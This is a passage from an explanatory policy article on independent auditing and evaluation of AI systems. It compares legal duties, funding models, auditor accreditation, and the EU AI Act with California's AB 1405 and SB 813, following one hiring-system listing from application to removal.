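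More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September suggesting possible terms for outside evaluations. They want evaluators to have full control over what they write and to disclose conflicts of interest. They also want developers to give several groups of evaluators the same access as the company's own safety staff, which makes it harder for a developer to punish one group without the others noticing.

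### Whether a legal duty helps

If assessment were compulsory, developers could not avoid a strict assessor by skipping assessment altogether. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues recently concluded that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement. O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

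Requiring assessment by law may make developers less cooperative, but the effect is easy to overstate because a legal duty also changes who takes part. Suppose ten developers volunteer for assessment and cooperate fully, and then a new law brings in thirty reluctant ones that do the minimum. The share that cooperates fully falls from 100 to 25 percent, although no developer has become less cooperative and thirty more have had at least a basic check. The law does harm only if it also leads the first ten to do less, or if a minimal check misleads buyers about the thirty newcomers.

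Bauer-Kahan argues the opposite, that strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show. Both could be right about different laws. A duty to obtain "an audit" encourages developers to buy the cheapest one, which is harder to do if the law requires them to let an assigned assessor examine specified records. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues also recommend that audits examine an AI company's incentives as well as its technology. A developer doing the minimum would be unlikely to volunteer for that.

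### Changing who pays and who chooses

Developers and governments could pay assessors from a common fund, which Anthropic and Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists support. If five developers contributed equally, one that objected to a report could cut the fund by a fifth at most by withdrawing, and all the assessors would share the loss, not just the one that wrote the report. But a common fund alone would not stop a developer from choosing a friendly assessor or refusing access to a strict one.

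Siegel Singh and Nicholas Garcia propose a fuller remedy in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026). A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, help finance them through fees that companies opt into, and assign them to audits. This proposal comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, but it would also need something like the repeat measurements used there.

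The opt-in fee is the weak point, since a developer that dislikes its assigned auditor can presumably leave. Concentrating accreditation, money and assignments in one body would also make that body a tempting target. The Federation proposal warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, so government oversight of the clearinghouse is a concern too. Assigning auditors by a published lottery from a qualified pool would leave officials with fewer favors to trade.

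Siegel Singh also wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. This costs little and would expose an assessor whose tests are trivial. It conflicts somewhat with keeping the questions secret, but an assessor can keep its live questions private and still publish retired examples and explain how it samples questions and scores answers.

The UK has moved more cautiously. In its 2025 roadmap for the AI assurance industry, the government planned a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors. Professional certification or registration might follow later. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. Defining the skills before certifying assessors makes sense when nobody agrees on what a competent assessor must know, but a voluntary code doesn't change who chooses and pays the assessor.

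California may soon go much further. On 18 November the state released recommendations from its agencies and four outside experts, including Hadfield. Under these proposals, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It would also license IVOs and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters reports that the group recommends only that the state consider having its officials assign assessors, which would address Scholl's main objection.

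Another recommendation is to add a surcharge to auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. This might help smaller research groups, but it would make audits more expensive, which could discourage audits while they remain voluntary. These are all proposals, and legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December.

Hadfield is well qualified to advise on an idea she helped invent, but she is unlikely to be its strongest critic. Tino Cuéllar, her co-author on the 2023 registry proposal, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and welcomed the recommendations on the company's behalf. Such overlaps are inevitable in a small field, and they are a good reason to publish the advice and the objections to it, and to seek reviewers from outside the group.

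### One listing from application to removal

Suppose a developer wants an official listing for an AI system that ranks job applicants, and a private assessor will test it. No existing law covers every stage of such a listing, but several cover some of the stages.

When the developer applies, the main risks are that it will try several assessors and hide the failures, or that an official will delay the application to extract something from the developer. Where an outside assessor is involved, the EU's AI Act requires the developer to declare that it has not lodged the same application elsewhere, and requires assessors to tell one another about the approvals they refuse. California's laws have no equivalent, so a developer there could commission three audits and show customers only the best. To reduce the risk of deliberate delay, a registry could publish the date of every application and require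 written reasons for any decision that takes longer than, say, 60 days. China's filing system has no public record of this kind.

California has more detailed rules than Europe on independence during the assessment, and its auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, but the developer still chooses the auditor. In Europe, most hiring systems will not have an outside assessor. Assigning auditors at random would help in California, and unannounced repeat tests of a sample of systems would help in both places.

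The result also has to reach the public. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report only to the client. An entry in the EU's database will list any outside assessor and the certificate's expiry date. A useful entry would also include the version tested and the assessment's scope and limitations. In most cases, publishing these details would not reveal a trade secret.

If a developer retrains a system after it has been assessed, the AI Act requires a new assessment when the change is a "substantial modification". This doesn't include changes to a learning system that the provider specified in advance and the first assessment covered. The FDA's change plans for medical devices work in a similar way. Under both sets of rules, the developer is usually the first to decide whether a change is large enough to require another review. AB 1405 gives auditors 90 days to report changes to their own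 published details, but has no rule about changes to the systems they have audited.

An expiry date limits the damage from updates that nobody reports. AI Act certificates for systems like this one can last up to four years. In the earlier example of monthly updates, the chance that a listed system was still safe fell to 57 percent after one year, and it would fall to 19 percent after four. The example is pessimistic because it assumes that no update triggers a new assessment, but it suggests that annual renewal would suit AI better than a period designed for products that change more slowly.

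Next, a customer discovers that the system has been rejecting applicants because of a disability. The AI Act generally gives providers 15 days to report serious incidents, which include violations of fundamental rights. California's 15-day rule covers only critical safety incidents at developers of advanced models, and the November recommendations would shorten it to 48 hours. A report doesn't automatically change what buyers see on a list in either place. A registry could mark the entry "under review" and set a date by which the mark must be confirmed or removed, so that a rival or an official couldn't do lasting damage with a weak allegation.

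AB 1405 lets any individual report an auditor's misconduct, which may be the only way the state learns that a developer paid for a favorable audit. A developer's employee could also file a report to retaliate against an auditor who failed the company's product. Keeping complaints confidential until someone has investigated them, and recording who benefits from each one, would make retaliation less effective.

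If the evidence proves sound, the European assessor can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the developer fixes the problem by a deadline. The assessor must act proportionately and give reasons. SB 813 requires California's agency to write procedures for suspending IVOs that take into account factors such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. One ground is conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. This is broad enough to cover unforeseen misconduct, but officials could also use it to threaten an IVO that has annoyed them. AB 1405 provides for removal and referral to the attorney general but not for suspension, so the agency may leave minor violations unpunished because removal seems too harsh.

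The AI Act requires a procedure for appealing assessors' decisions. AB 1405 gives auditors written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest their removal. But the agency seeking the removal also decides how the auditor can contest it, and the law sets no time limit. SB 813 doesn't specify an appeal for applicants who are refused recognition, although the agency could add one.

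A dangerous system may hurt people if it stays listed for months during an appeal, but immediate removal gives officials great power over a developer that cannot wait for the outcome. An emergency suspension that expires after 14 days, unless someone outside the agency confirms it, would reduce both risks. These limits would matter even more for the emergency shutdown power proposed in California's November recommendations, because a shutdown could do a developer far more harm than losing a listing.

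Removal also affects people who relied on the entry. When a European authority withdraws an assessor's designation, it has to examine the effect on certificates the assessor issued and have the unjustified ones suspended or withdrawn. AB 1405 has no rule on the earlier audits of an auditor that loses its registration, and it doesn't require the registry to keep listing former auditors. An employer that looked up the registration number on a three-year-old audit might find nothing, and couldn't tell whether the auditor had retired or had sold a false report.
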